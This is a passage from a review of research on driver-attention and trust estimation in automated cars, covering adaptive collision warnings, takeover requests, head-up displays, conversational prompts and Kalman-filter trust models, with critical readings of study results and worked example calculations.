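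The team compared several methods on 60 video recordings of real-road driving in which a collision warning had sounded. People annotated the drivers' gaze by hand, and three observers judged whether each situation had needed a warning. The reported rates are consistent with 15 situations that needed a warning and 31 that did not, so 14 of the 60 recordings appear to be missing from the scores. The counts below are derived from those rates.

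| Method | Needed warnings given (of 15) | Needless warnings given (of 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional warning | 6 | 5 |
| AttenD, gaze only | 9 | 12 |
| AttenD, only when the gap is also too short | 1 | 0 |
| Conventional warning plus the driver's belief | 11 | 9 |
| Traffic-forecasting network | 14 | 29 |
| Traffic-forecasting network plus the driver's belief | 14 | 26 |

Adding the driver's belief to the conventional warning produced five more useful warnings and four more needless ones. About 55% of warnings were useful either way. The paper's claim that its method reduces false positives is true compared with gaze-only AttenD, but not compared with the conventional warning. By the warning rule, adding the driver's belief is an improvement if B is more than 0.8 times C, which seems likely when a collision is possible.

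The trade-off would be worse in ordinary driving, because the team chose a higher share of serious situations than drivers normally meet. If the same rates applied to all 2,033 original alerts, and only the 160 more serious ones needed a warning, the new method would give about 53 more useful warnings and 242 more needless ones. B would then have to be at least 4.5 times C.

Two features of the test may also favour the new method. The observers could see the driver's face and were told to consider her attention, so their judgements partly reflect the information that the method uses. Every recording also came from a moment when the car's existing system had already sounded a warning, so the test could not count extra false alarms that the new method might give during the rest of the driving.

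### Letting a live estimate control the warning

Recordings cannot show how drivers respond to a warning that depends on their own attention. In three field tests, a camera measured the driver's attention and the car used the result immediately. In all three, participants were driving manually, not taking over from automation.

*On-Road Evaluation of the SAVE-IT Vehicle Prototype* (LeBlanc, Eby and colleagues, 2008) tested a car with a camera that tracked which way the driver's head was turned. The car suppressed lane departure warnings if the driver had faced forward at any time in the previous two seconds. For collision warnings, it varied the reaction time used to calculate the warning distance. The ordinary version assumed 2.6 seconds unless the driver was braking. The adaptive version assumed 0.6 seconds if the driver was facing forward, and up to 3.6 seconds if the driver had been turned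 away for more than two seconds.

For a driver closing at 10 m/s on a car moving at a steady speed, the ordinary warning would come at about 36 metres. The adaptive warning would come at 16 metres if she was facing forward and at 46 metres after a long look away. Attentive drivers often braked or changed lanes before the delayed warning was due, so they never received it.

Twelve people drove about 85 miles (137 km) on public roads with the ordinary version, and eleven of them also completed the route with the adaptive one. Lane departure warnings fell 88%, from 9.0 to 1.0 per 100 miles, and collision warnings fell 60%, from 6.0 to 2.4. The researchers had set the collision warnings to come unusually early so that drivers would experience enough of them, and suggest the reduction might be smaller with a commercial system.

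Most of the remaining lane warnings came from measurement errors. In eight out of ten, the driver was facing forward but the camera missed it. In the other two, her head was turned but her eyes were on the road. The adaptive version also gave five collision warnings that the ordinary one would not have. All five came during lane changes, while drivers were checking their mirrors or side windows, as they should.

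The more serious question is whether the car suppressed any warning that a driver needed. LeBlanc and colleagues reviewed 53 suppressed collision warnings and judged the driver attentive each time. But nobody crashed or nearly crashed on these drives, so the test could not show how the system would perform when a warning mattered most. The researchers think some harmful delays are probably inevitable, and they suggest adding a drowsiness detector because a driver who is falling asleep may still face forward as she drifts out of her lane.

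On a test track, the team tried to surprise 26 drivers by having the vehicle ahead brake while they entered an address into the navigation system. Only 27 of the 52 attempts worked, because many drivers looked up in time. Among those 27, drivers with the adaptive version braked significantly sooner after the vehicle ahead began to slow. The difference was not significant among the seven drivers who were surprised with both versions. The evidence that live adaptation reduces the number of warnings is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it helps distracted drivers respond.

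Karlsson, Apoy and colleagues (2016), in *EyesOnRoad*, used a live estimate to discourage long glances away from the road, whether or not there was a hazard. Ten Volvo employees drove cars with a gaze camera in daily life. For ten weeks, the system only recorded when it would have warned them. It then gave warnings for eight weeks and returned to silent recording for four. Most warnings followed a single glance away that lasted more than about three seconds. The system flashed a red light on the windscreen and sounded a tone, but only on fairly straight roads at more than 60 km/h.

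Drivers triggered slightly fewer warnings per kilometre while the warnings were active, but the difference was not significant. Some drivers improved greatly, some did not change and others got worse. The average glance away from the road grew longer over the study, which the researchers could not explain. Most drivers found the warnings helpful, but many said they came a bit early. This may be because the system did not consider how dangerous the situation was, so it warned drivers on an empty road as readily as in dense traffic. It also counted only a small area straight ahead as the road, which excluded the mirrors.

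Ahlstrom, Kircher and Kircher (2013), in *A Gaze-Based Driver Distraction Warning System and Its Effect on Visual Behavior*, tested AttenD in a similar way. Seven people drove an instrumented car for an average of 4,351 km each, and the seat vibrated when their attention buffer ran out. Seven drivers are enough to find out whether such a system works in daily use, but far too few to measure its effect on crashes.

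Production cars have used this kind of live adaptation before. According to Karlsson and colleagues, Toyota introduced a driver camera in a Lexus in 2006 and used it to change the threshold for collision warnings, aiming to reduce nuisance alerts.

### Reminders that grow stronger

A car does not have to choose between silence and a full alarm. It can begin with a small light and move on to a loud tone if the driver does not respond. The warning rule explains why this can work. Suppose a light has a benefit of 4 and a cost of 0.5, while an alarm has a benefit of 10 and a cost of 5. The light is worth using when p is above 0.11. The alarm is better than the light only when:

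10p − 5(1 − p) > 4p − 0.5(1 − p)

The car should do nothing when p is below 0.11, show the light when p is between 0.11 and 0.43, and sound the alarm when p is above 0.43. As time runs out, the extra benefit of the alarm grows, so the car should switch to it at a lower p.

The car in LeBlanc and colleagues' study flashed an amber light if the driver's head stayed turned away for a long time, and gave a stronger warning, a red light and a sound, for a possible collision. None of the three field tests compared an escalating reminder with a single one, so they don't show how much escalation helps.

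The driver's response to the gentle stage can also be hard to interpret. If she keeps reading after a reminder to watch the road, that is good reason to escalate the warning. If a light directs her to the van and she doesn't look, she may have missed the light or may already know about the van.

### Takeover requests that suit the driver and the scene

When the automation reaches its limit, the car must issue a takeover request even if the driver is fully aware, whereas other warnings are optional. The car can adapt only the request's timing, its strength and where it appears, and it can choose the timing freely only for events it knows about in advance.

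*Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) used a driving simulator to study when and where to show takeover requests. One experiment, with 37 people, compared time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds. The other, with 29 people, compared a message on the windscreen with one on a tablet 30 cm to the right of the steering wheel. The simulated drives covered rural and urban roads, and participants typed text or searched for items on a screen until the request came.

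The researchers recommend longer time budgets and windscreen messages for non-hazardous takeovers in complex surroundings, and shorter time budgets and messages placed lower down for hazardous takeovers in simple surroundings. They also suggest giving drivers more time in heavy traffic at any speed, which agrees with the earlier finding that people take longer to understand what is happening on a busier road.

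The recommendation to use shorter time budgets for hazards needs more caution. If a car can give the driver 12 seconds, giving only four adds little safety, because hurried responses tend to be harsh. In an experiment by Sadeghian Borojeni and colleagues, which Gomaa and colleagues cite, drivers on curves even responded more slowly to urgent signals than to less urgent ones.

The experimenters set the time budget and display in advance, so these rules are proposals for an adaptive system, not results from one. A car using them would have to recognise the driver's current task and the complexity of the scene, and errors in either would reduce any benefit. Showing the message in the wrong place could be particularly harmful, because a driver looking down at her phone may not see anything on the windscreen.

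### Warnings that point to the unseen hazard

A tone alerts the driver that something is wrong, but she still has to find out what. A car that estimates her awareness of each road user separately could point out the one she has probably missed. In *Driver Inattention Detection based on Eye Gaze–Road Event Correlation*, Fletcher and Zelinsky describe an early prototype they built that compares the driver's gaze with events on the road and warns her about those she has missed. They acknowledge that looking at something does not prove that she has noticed it.

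*Visionary Co-Driver* (Xiang, Lei et al., 2025) uses gaze to remove warnings rather than trigger them. The system marks every road user it classifies as risky with a shape on a windscreen display, and points to each one with a coloured arc at the edge of the view. Once the driver looks at a mark, it shrinks and its arc disappears, so the risks she hasn't looked at stand out more. In effect, the system treats her as unaware of a risk until she looks at its mark, and as aware of it from then on.

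Participants sat in a mock-up of a car and watched recorded street scenes, which the researchers paused to ask SAGAT questions. Among the 36 people with usable data, accuracy for pedestrians was 0.55 with an ordinary display, 0.60 with a display that marked only dangerous vehicles, and 0.67 with the new system. Accuracy for all objects hardly changed, ranging from 0.60 to 0.61. The participants were 22 years old on average and drove about 400 km a year, so more experienced drivers might benefit less.

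The comparison does not isolate the effect of tracking gaze, because no group saw the same pedestrian markers without the shrinking. The system is also too slow for a takeover. It originally needed almost 17 seconds to assess two seconds of video. The researchers estimate that newer components would reduce this to 2.3 seconds, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 32 metres.

Drivers can understand some hazards only in relation to other things on the road. *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (2025) proposes a series of markers that guides the driver's gaze to the hazard through other places that affect what she should do. The next marker appears when her gaze reaches the current one. At the roadworks, the markers might lead her from the cones to the lorry and then to the van in her mirror. Each marker takes part of the time budget, so the car would have to leave out anything she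 can safely discover later.

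## Adapting the car's displays and driving to the driver's awareness

A warning helps only if the car has detected a danger and the driver still has time to respond. The car could also keep her partly informed while she reads, so that she has less to learn when the takeover request comes. It could change its driving to give her more time, or talk to her about what is coming.

### Keeping the driver informed before a request

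*Buzz Buzz*, a doctoral thesis at Rice University (Pandey, 2021), used touch to inform drivers whose eyes are occupied, for example by reading. Participants wore an armband with two small vibrating devices and learned five vibration patterns, which stood for an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road and a closed road. In a pilot test, 14 people recognised the patterns about 86% of the time while playing a phone game. The cues came 25 seconds before the event and were not takeover requests, so drivers could carry on with what they were doing.

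The main experiment used data from 134 students, who played the same game during a simulated Level 4 drive. Students with the armband correctly identified an average of 4.33 of the five events, compared with 3.25 for those without it. They also looked up at the road less often (36 times, compared with 134), did just as well at the game and did not find the cues disruptive.

This is good evidence that people can learn a few vibration patterns and interpret them while busy. It is weaker evidence of situation awareness, because the questions were about the events the cues signalled. The cues significantly improved answers about perception for two of the five events, comprehension for two and projection for one. The roadworks pattern was easy to confuse with the animal pattern, and roadworks was the only event people did not identify significantly more often with the cues.

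The drop in glances could be a drawback. Over 16 minutes of driving, people with the armband looked up about twice a minute instead of eight times. A driver who looks up less often knows less about the vehicles around her, and a vibration that means "roadworks" gives her no information about the van. Pandey did not include any takeovers, so we don't know whether the cues would help or hinder a driver who has to resume control.

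### Helping drivers catch silent failures

A cue like this works only if the car detects what is ahead. In a silent failure, the automation misses a hazard or plans a path into it, and sends no takeover request because it has not detected a problem. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) simulated partial automation (Level 2) and tested whether a head-up display, which places images over the driver's view of the road, could help drivers catch these failures themselves.

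Each of the 48 drivers had one of four displays:

- **Detected objects:** coloured boxes around the vehicles, pedestrians and signs that the automation had detected.
- **Planned path:** a green line showing where the car would go over the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for its safety margin.
- **Both:** the boxes and the green line together.
- **Neither:** an ordinary view of the road.

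During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the green line ran into the hazard, or both. Half the drivers drove by day and half by night, so each combination of display and lighting had six drivers. Each driver encountered six failures on a city route. Three of the hazards, such as roadworks, were in plain view, and the other three, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle, were hidden at first. After each failure, drivers rated their awareness, their trust and how safe they felt.

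Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display (ratings ranged from 2.3 to 7). They also rated it 0.45 points higher than drivers who saw both the boxes and the line, possibly because the combined display was cluttered. The green line mainly raised trust. Compared with no display, trust was 16 points higher with the line alone and 21 points higher with both (answers ranged from 0 to 91). This is worrying because drivers gave these ratings just after the automation had failed.

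The paper counts 186 successful takeovers and 32 failed ones, although 48 drivers with six events each would make 288. The displays had no significant direct effect on success. Wang and colleagues also tested for mediation, in which a display improves awareness and better awareness improves the takeover. For the boxes, this indirect effect is:

0.840 (display to awareness) × 0.512 (awareness to success) = 0.43

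The last column of the table shows the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The units come from the statistical model and are useful mainly for comparing displays.

| Display | Effect through awareness | Direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.431 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Planned path | 0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 |
| Both | 0.209 | −0.018 | 0.191 |

All three effects through awareness were significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays helped mainly by improving awareness. For the planned path, however, the direct effect cancels the whole benefit. The direct effects are too uncertain to show that the green line did harm, but there is no sign that it helped overall. The ratings are also weak evidence for their conclusion, because drivers gave them already knowing how the takeover had gone.

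Any gain in takeover time was small. Each extra point of awareness was associated with a takeover about 0.16 seconds earlier, so the 0.61 points from the boxes would make takeovers about a tenth of a second earlier, or 1.3 metres at 50 km/h. Darkness made a bigger difference, with drivers taking over 0.59 seconds later at night and succeeding less often. The paper's discussion describes night-time drivers as more aware, but its tables show they were less aware.

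### Modelling what the driver believes

The armband and the head-up displays gave drivers the same information whether or not they had already seen the hazard. SituSYS, Suchan and Osterloh's system from the German SituWare project, is meant to draw attention only to what the driver has missed. While she looks elsewhere, its model of her memory assumes that she expects each vehicle she has noticed to keep the same speed:

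believed position = last seen position + last seen speed × time since she looked

Suppose a driver sees a van 40 metres behind her, gaining at 2 m/s. Five seconds later, she would expect it to be 30 metres behind. If it has sped up and is only 15 metres behind, her modelled belief is wrong by 15 metres, and a display could direct her back to the mirror. This works only if she judged the van's initial speed correctly. In the Delft clip experiment, people were still getting better at judging speeds after 12 seconds.

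The software also models the gaps she thinks are available. It defines a gap as the space between two consecutive vehicles in a lane, counting only vehicles she has noticed. If she has seen the lorry and a car behind the van, but not the van, her modelled view contains a gap where the van is. SituSYS then lists the lane changes that would be possible in that view, which helps identify the vehicles she needs to know about.

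The software can update the model about 30 times a second with up to 20 other vehicles on the road. Suchan and Osterloh tried it on a simulated takeover at roadworks, but left testing whether the complete system improves takeovers to later research.

### Slowing down to buy time

Displays help the driver use the time she has, and the car can also give her more. If an event is predictable, the car can send the takeover request earlier. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) suggests doing this for drivers who trust the automation more than its reliability warrants. The car can also leave a larger gap to the vehicle ahead. At 120 km/h, increasing the gap from two seconds to three adds 33 metres, which gives the driver an extra second to respond if that vehicle brakes just after she takes over. Before a planned exit, the car could stay behind a lorry so that she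 does not have to take over while overtaking it.

For roadworks that the car detects only 200 metres ahead, the main option is to slow down. Let D be the distance to the cones, v₀ the car's current speed, v₁ the lower speed and a the deceleration. The time until the car reaches the cones is:

(v₀ − v₁) / a + [D − (v₀² − v₁²) / 2a] / v₁

The first part is the time spent braking, and the second is the time to cover the remaining distance at the lower speed. The table assumes the car starts at 120 km/h and brakes at 4 m/s² as soon as it detects the cones. The last column shows how long the car can wait before it must brake again, at the same rate, to stop short of them.

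| Car slows to | Time until it reaches the cones | Latest time to start stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h (no change) | 6.0 s | 1.8 s |
| 80 km/h | 8.3 s | 5.5 s |
| 60 km/h | 9.9 s | 7.8 s |
| 40 km/h | 12.4 s | 11.1 s |

A car that stays at 120 km/h has to decide within 1.8 seconds whether to stop, which is sooner than most drivers can take over. If it slows to 60 km/h, it reaches the cones 3.9 seconds later and can delay that decision by another six seconds.

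A prediction of how soon the driver will be ready to take over can help the car choose a speed. If she will be ready in seven seconds, slowing to 80 km/h is not enough, because the car would have to begin braking to a stop after 5.5 seconds. At 60 km/h, it can keep control until she is ready and still stop if she does not respond. If she is already looking at the road and will be ready in four seconds, 80 km/h is slow enough.

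Slowing down further can create other dangers. Braking at 4 m/s² may surprise the driver behind. If traffic in the next lane is moving at 80 km/h, a driver who merges at 40 km/h has vehicles closing on her at 11 m/s. The calculation also assumes that the car can see 200 metres ahead, so it does not help with a silent failure.

### Experiments that changed who was in control

Few experiments have used a live estimate of the driver's state to change how a car drives. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* describes reliable real-time estimation as a necessary first step towards cars that adapt in this way. Two experiments at Delft University of Technology used a simpler signal, whether the driver was looking at the screen of a desktop simulator. Neither included a Level 3 takeover request.

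In *Adaptive automation* (2018), 31 people drove at a constant 70 km/h on an empty road and changed a CD when they heard a beep. They drove the route in three ways. In one, they steered throughout. In another, the car took over the steering when they had looked away for 1.5 seconds and gave it back after they had looked at the road for a total of 4.5 seconds. In the third, the car steered until they looked away for 1.5 seconds, then handed the steering to them.

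| Median result | Driver always steers | Car steers when driver looks away | Car steers until driver looks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| People who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

Handing the steering to a distracted driver produced the smallest average deviation from the lane centre, but also the largest single deviation, 3.14 metres. The lane was five metres wide, so the middle of the car was over the line. The steering wheel may have contributed, because it was not always centred when control was transferred. Most people preferred to have the car take over when they looked away, but they also looked away more often when it did. Looking away more did little harm on an empty road with automation that never failed, but on a real road it could make drivers less aware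 just as they come to depend on the system.

Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, tested a version that also slowed the car down. They split 91 students into groups, and every student did a number task on a laptop during a drive of less than three minutes. In the gaze-only version, the car took control whenever it classed the driver as distracted. In the other version, it took control only if it classed the driver as distracted and was also about to leave the road or hit something. They also programmed the automation to drive into two obstacles, a fallen tree and a stalled motorcycle, to simulate detection errors.

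| Version | Share of time under automated control | Satisfaction (0–10)* | Obstacles hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze only | 56% | 3.9 | 12 of 52 |
| Gaze and danger | 17% | 6.3 | 33 of 50 |
| Manual driving | None | Not asked | 0 of 24 |

*Only drivers who could see on the dashboard when the car was in control.

The car intervened much less when intervention required both distraction and danger. It slowed drivers down less often, so they covered about 2,470 metres instead of 1,940, and they liked this version better. Cabrall and colleagues conclude that the change did not make driving less safe, partly because the time spent off the road did not rise significantly, but the number of obstacles hit is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

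The researchers attribute most of the 45 collisions to faults in the set-up. In 19, drivers tried to avoid the obstacle but could not regain control from the automation, and system malfunctions led to another 18. Because of a programming error, the system also classed drivers as attentive only after they had looked at the road for four seconds, instead of the intended two, and the motorcycle appeared only about two seconds before impact. These faults make the experiment a poor test of the idea, but they also show that if a car takes control from a distracted driver, she must be able to take it back immediately by steering or braking.

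Drivers and designers may also disagree about when the car should take control. In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) let drivers in a simulator switch adaptive cruise control on and off as they liked. The drivers used it less in complex surroundings, where a designer might want the car to do more.

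### A car that talks to its driver

Language models allow a car to ask questions and respond to the answers, instead of playing a fixed message. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) draws on earlier research, rather than a new experiment, to examine what this would mean for takeovers. In the paper's main example, the driver is watching a film when the car nears roadworks. The car tells her to stop the film and check the road. After a quick glance up, she says she is ready.

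The reply could mean that she is able to drive, that she trusts the car or that she is just being cooperative. The glance is also hard to interpret, because an eye tracker records the same thing whether or not the car told her to look. If she looks at the blocked lane without being asked, she may have realised that something is wrong, whereas after a prompt she may only be doing as she was told.

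Bayes' rule shows how much difference this can make. The odds that she understands the situation after a glance are:

odds before × P(glance if she understands) / P(glance if she does not)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the driver is as likely to understand the situation as not before she looks. Without a prompt, 80% of drivers who understand would glance at the blocked lane, as would 20% of those who don't, so her glance raises the probability that she understands to 80%. With a prompt, 95% of drivers who understand would look, but so would 90% of the others, so her glance raises the probability only to 51%. Whenever almost everyone looks when prompted, a glance will barely change the probability.

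The prompt may also work as intended, causing the driver to look and then understand the situation. Feng therefore separates behaviour that a question reveals from behaviour that it causes, and leaves open how well prompted engagement predicts good driving. In a test-track study by Cockram and colleagues, which Feng cites, conversation changed how sleepy the drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but it remains unresolved whether it improved their takeovers.

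The car could instead ask the driver which lane is open, a question she can answer reliably only if she has understood the scene. But if the question and answer take four seconds, a car at 120 km/h travels 133 metres in that time, and the driver has to listen and speak when she should be checking her mirrors. Feng argues that a question is worth asking only if the expected improvement in the car's decision outweighs the time and attention the exchange takes.

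The car also needs a safe action while it waits for an answer. Feng proposes choosing the question and the driving together, so that the car has planned how long to wait and what to do if the answer is unclear or never comes. In the roadworks example, a car that stays at 120 km/h has to start braking to a stop after 1.8 seconds, before a four-second exchange is over. If it slows to 60 km/h, it has 7.8 seconds, which is enough for one exchange but not for a second if the first answer is unclear.

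The messages "Please look ahead" and "you can continue reading" give the driver different responsibilities, and the car has to drive accordingly. Rephrasing a message with a language model could accidentally change what the driver thinks she is allowed to do.

These problems may not require a new kind of estimator. Feng acknowledges that refitting the model, or training it again on data from cars that talk, may be enough if the existing inputs already capture the relevant differences between drivers. If only the probabilities are wrong, developers can recalibrate them without retraining the model. Feng would add the conversation history as an input only if it explains differences in drivers' responses that the existing inputs don't.

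The invented figures suggest that recalibration would fail if the model could not tell prompted glances from spontaneous ones. If half of the car's observations follow a prompt, a model that ignores prompts would assign every glance a 61% probability of understanding. That is correct on average, but too low for a spontaneous glance (80%) and too high for a prompted one (51%). The second error is dangerous because the car could hand control to a driver who looked when prompted but did not understand the situation. Recalibration could work if the car always prompted the driver, or if other inputs, such as where she looked next, separated the two cases.

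Feng proposes to settle the matter by testing estimators on types of interaction, as well as drivers, that were absent from their training data. For example, developers might train an estimator on drivers who received a short instruction and test it on others whom the car asked about the open lane. If conversation history did not improve predictions in that test, a simpler model would be enough. The data should also include times when the car stayed silent, and experimenters should randomize when it speaks. Otherwise, prompts might appear to help only because the car used them in easier situations or with more responsive drivers.

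These tests need a separate measure of what the driver has understood. Colley and colleagues compared ways of presenting takeover information for the SituWare project. Feng cites their study as a reminder that drivers can rate such information more highly without becoming objectively more aware. Feng would also compare a car that plans its questions and driving together with one that plans them separately, with the same sensors and time budget for both. The comparison would count needless interruptions, missed chances to prepare the driver, and failures that follow when the car wrongly predicts, with high confidence, that the driver is ready.

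## Estimating the driver's trust while the car drives

A driver who has looked up from her book only twice in ten minutes on the motorway may trust the car completely, or she may have doubts about it but be too absorbed in the book to act on them. Estimating her trust is useful because drivers in Wang, Wang and colleagues' simulator experiment took longer to take over if they trusted the automation more. The car has to infer her trust from what she says, what she does and how her body reacts.

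### Ratings, behaviour and bodily signals

The simplest way to estimate drivers' trust is to ask them to rate it. Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues had drivers in a simulator rate their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds in *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022). The six-item scale in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) also covers the automation's performance, the risk and the non-driving task. Few drivers would tolerate such questions on a daily commute, so researchers mainly use ratings to train and test estimators that work from other signals.

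Ratings can also be hard to interpret. In *Vehicle Automation Field Test* (2020), 11 of 13 drivers said they trusted the automation when they had no other task, 6 when they were reading, and 3 when they were writing on a phone. The drivers may have been judging how quickly they could step in, rather than how well the car could drive.

Behaviour is easier to record on a normal journey. The car can measure how long the driver leaves the automation on, how often she takes control and where she looks. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) measures glances in two ways. Monitoring ratio is the share of time a driver spends looking at the road, and monitoring frequency is how often she switches between the road and something else. A driver who looks up once a minute for 30 seconds has the same monitoring ratio as one who looks up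 15 times a minute for two seconds each, but a much lower monitoring frequency.

Researchers also record skin conductance, heart rate and the brain's electrical activity. These signals change from second to second without any action by the driver, but they respond to many things besides trust.

| Observation | Usual interpretation | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves the automation on | Trust | She wants to finish a chapter |
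| She takes control | Distrust | She enjoys driving |
| She often looks at the road | Distrust | She is bored, or believes it is her duty |
| Her skin conductance rises | Distrust | Her book is exciting |

### When the signals point the wrong way

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, tested whether eye movements and brain activity vary with trust. Thirteen people experienced three automated drives on the same simulated route. The car drove normally in one, aggressively in another (cornering too wide and hitting kerbs) and hesitantly in the third (with long stops and early braking). Trust ratings fell significantly after the aggressive drive but not after the hesitant one.

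The number of long fixations (over 400 milliseconds) did not follow the trust ratings. It rose from an average of 115 in the normal drive to 134 in the aggressive drive and 201 in the hesitant one. An estimator that treated long fixations as distrust would have wrongly identified the hesitant drive as less trusted than the aggressive one. Li and colleagues suggest that the long fixations in the hesitant drive may still reflect reduced trust in the car's decisions. A simpler explanation is that a car that keeps stopping takes longer to cover the route, which leaves more time for fixations of every kind. Long fixations lasted about the same in all three drives, averaging 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. Participants were also told to monitor the car continuously, so they had to watch the road whether or not they trusted the car.

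Brain activity did not clearly differ between the two drives either. Electrical power over the front of the brain fell in both, although trust fell significantly in only one.

Studies differ on the direction of some effects. In Ayoub and colleagues' experiment, higher skin conductance went with higher trust, but Walker and colleagues, whom they cite, found the opposite. Ayoub and colleagues suggest that drivers who trusted the car enjoyed their game of Tetris more, and that the excitement raised their skin conductance.

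*TRUCE-AV* (Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no single method captures trust accurately and that studies should combine at least two. Combining signals helps most when they go wrong for different reasons. For example, a driver reading an absorbing book keeps her eyes off the road and also has a reason to leave the automation on, so observing both behaviors is not much better evidence of trust than observing either alone.

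### Trust as a hidden state

An estimator can also use recent events during the drive. If the car has missed a hazard, the driver's trust has probably fallen, even if she soon goes back to her book. A Kalman filter combines this expectation with new observations of her, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain.

*A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* reviews ten earlier estimators of trust, workload and similar states. Two of them track trust in automated driving, and both are Kalman filters. The one by Azevedo-Sa and colleagues treats trust as a hidden number from 0 to 100 that changes at each event:

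next trust = a × current trust + effect of the event + random change

The event is a correct alarm, a false alarm or a missed hazard, and each has a different effect on trust. Trust then affects three behaviours: how much of the time the driver looks at her non-driving task, how well she does at that task and how much of the time she uses the automation. In the model, each of these rises in proportion to trust, with some random variation.

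After each event, the filter first predicts the new level of trust and then corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (trust implied by behaviour − prediction)

K = variance of prediction / (variance of prediction + variance of behaviour)

This example uses invented figures and only one kind of behaviour. Suppose the car misses a hazard and the filter predicts that the driver's trust has fallen from 60 to 55, with a standard deviation of 10. She then spends as much time on her task as a typical driver whose trust is 70. The estimate from behaviour has a standard deviation of 20, so K is 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2, and the new trust estimate is 55 + 0.2 × (70 − 55) = 58. If behaviour were as reliable as the prediction, K would be 0.5 and the estimate would be 62.5.

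To find the real values, the researchers had 80 people use a simulated Level 3 car that could not steer around obstacles. While the car drove, participants searched for the letter Q among Os on a separate screen. Each person completed two drives with 12 events. Depending on the group, either all the alarms were correct or four events in each drive were false alarms, misses or a mixture of the two. After each event, participants stopped the car and rated the change in their trust on a five-point scale, from a significant decrease to a significant increase.

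The researchers fitted the model to 76 people and tested it on the other four, one from each group. The typical error was below 10 points for one person and below 20 for the other three. In some drives the estimate started far from the person's reported trust and moved closer as more events occurred. Testing on unseen drivers is fairer than how most of the awareness and takeover predictors were tested, but four people are too few to show how well the filter would work for other drivers. The results also lack a comparison with simply guessing each group's average trust.

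One of the four participants reported less trust after a false alarm but then looked at the letter task more, used the automation more and scored more points, so the filter raised its trust estimate. The scoring may have contributed to such cases, because a high score could earn participants a bonus of up to $35. They were also not allowed to do the letter task while driving manually, so anyone who wanted points had to leave the automation on. The filter nevertheless treats the three kinds of behaviour as independent evidence, so it understates the uncertainty in its estimate.

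The filter also needs each event labeled as a correct alarm, a false alarm or a miss. The simulator supplied these labels, but a real car that fails to detect a hazard can't immediately identify the miss. The driver braking suddenly might indicate one, but she could also be braking for another reason.

The size of an event's effect may also differ between designs. Participants in this experiment usually reported lower trust after a false alarm. In Ayoub and colleagues' experiment, trust averaged 7.7 out of 10 among drivers who received false alarms, which was not significantly different from the 8.0 among those who received only correct ones. It averaged 5.6 among drivers whose car missed hazards.

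The review's other filter, by Hu and colleagues, also uses how often the driver intervenes and how risky she says the drive feels. *Continuous Trust Estimation Method Based on Kalman Filtering in Human-Machine Co-Driving* estimates trust from how people drive during different traffic events.

### When trust becomes reliance

A Kalman filter estimates how much the driver trusts the car but not whether she will switch the automation off. That also depends on how risky the road seems to her and how busy she is. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, therefore model trust (T), perceived risk (R) and mental workload (W) together. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that follows the same kind of equation:

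x(k+1) = a × x(k) + b × d(k) + c

Here x is trust, risk or workload, k counts the seconds, and d is 1 in roadworks and 0 elsewhere. The value of a determines how slowly the state changes, b is the effect of the roadworks, and a and c together set the level to which the state returns on an ordinary road. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if at least one of these conditions holds:

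T > θ(T), or R < θ(R), or W > θ(W)

The three thresholds θ differ from person to person. Together with a, b and c for each of the three states, they give the model 12 parameters, few enough to fit to about eight minutes of one person's driving.

Suppose that for trust a is 0.98, b is −0.004 and c is 0.014. On an ordinary road, trust settles at c / (1 − a) = 0.7. In roadworks, it moves towards (b + c) / (1 − a) = 0.5. After k seconds in the roadworks it is:

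T = 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.98^k

The time constant, after which about 63% of the change is complete, is −1 / ln(0.98), or about 50 seconds. If the driver's trust threshold is 0.6, her trust falls below it after about 34 seconds. The model then predicts that she will take control, unless she perceives little risk or has a high workload. If the roadworks last 20 seconds, her trust falls only to 0.63 and she leaves the automation on.

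At this rate, trust would fall only from 0.70 to 0.67 during a seven-second time budget. A car therefore needs a trust estimate before the takeover request, while it can still give the driver an earlier warning.

The thresholds help the car interpret ratings, because people use rating scales differently. Jeevanandam and Jain compare a driver with trust of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3 to one with trust of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4. The first driver is far from switching the automation off, and they suggest giving her a longer time budget. But a large margin above the threshold means only that she is likely to keep using the automation. If the automation is very reliable, her trust may be justified.

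In the experiment, sixteen people, mostly women in their early twenties, rode through a simulated city with several sets of roadworks. They could switch the automation on or off whenever they liked. At some red lights and stop signs, the researchers paused the simulation and asked them to rate trust, risk and workload.

When Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to each person's whole drive, the typical error was at most 0.1 for all three states in 9 of the 16 people. For 13 people, the model also correctly predicted more than 80% of the time whether the automation was on. Some of these people were easy to predict. The fitted model never changed its prediction for four people, but it was still right 100% of the time for two of them, who never switched the automation on or off, and 90% of the time for a third.

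In the other 12, trust crossed its threshold in nine, sometimes together with perceived risk or workload. In the remaining three, only perceived risk crossed its threshold. If the model is right about those three, their use of the automation reflected how dangerous the road seemed more than how much they trusted the car.

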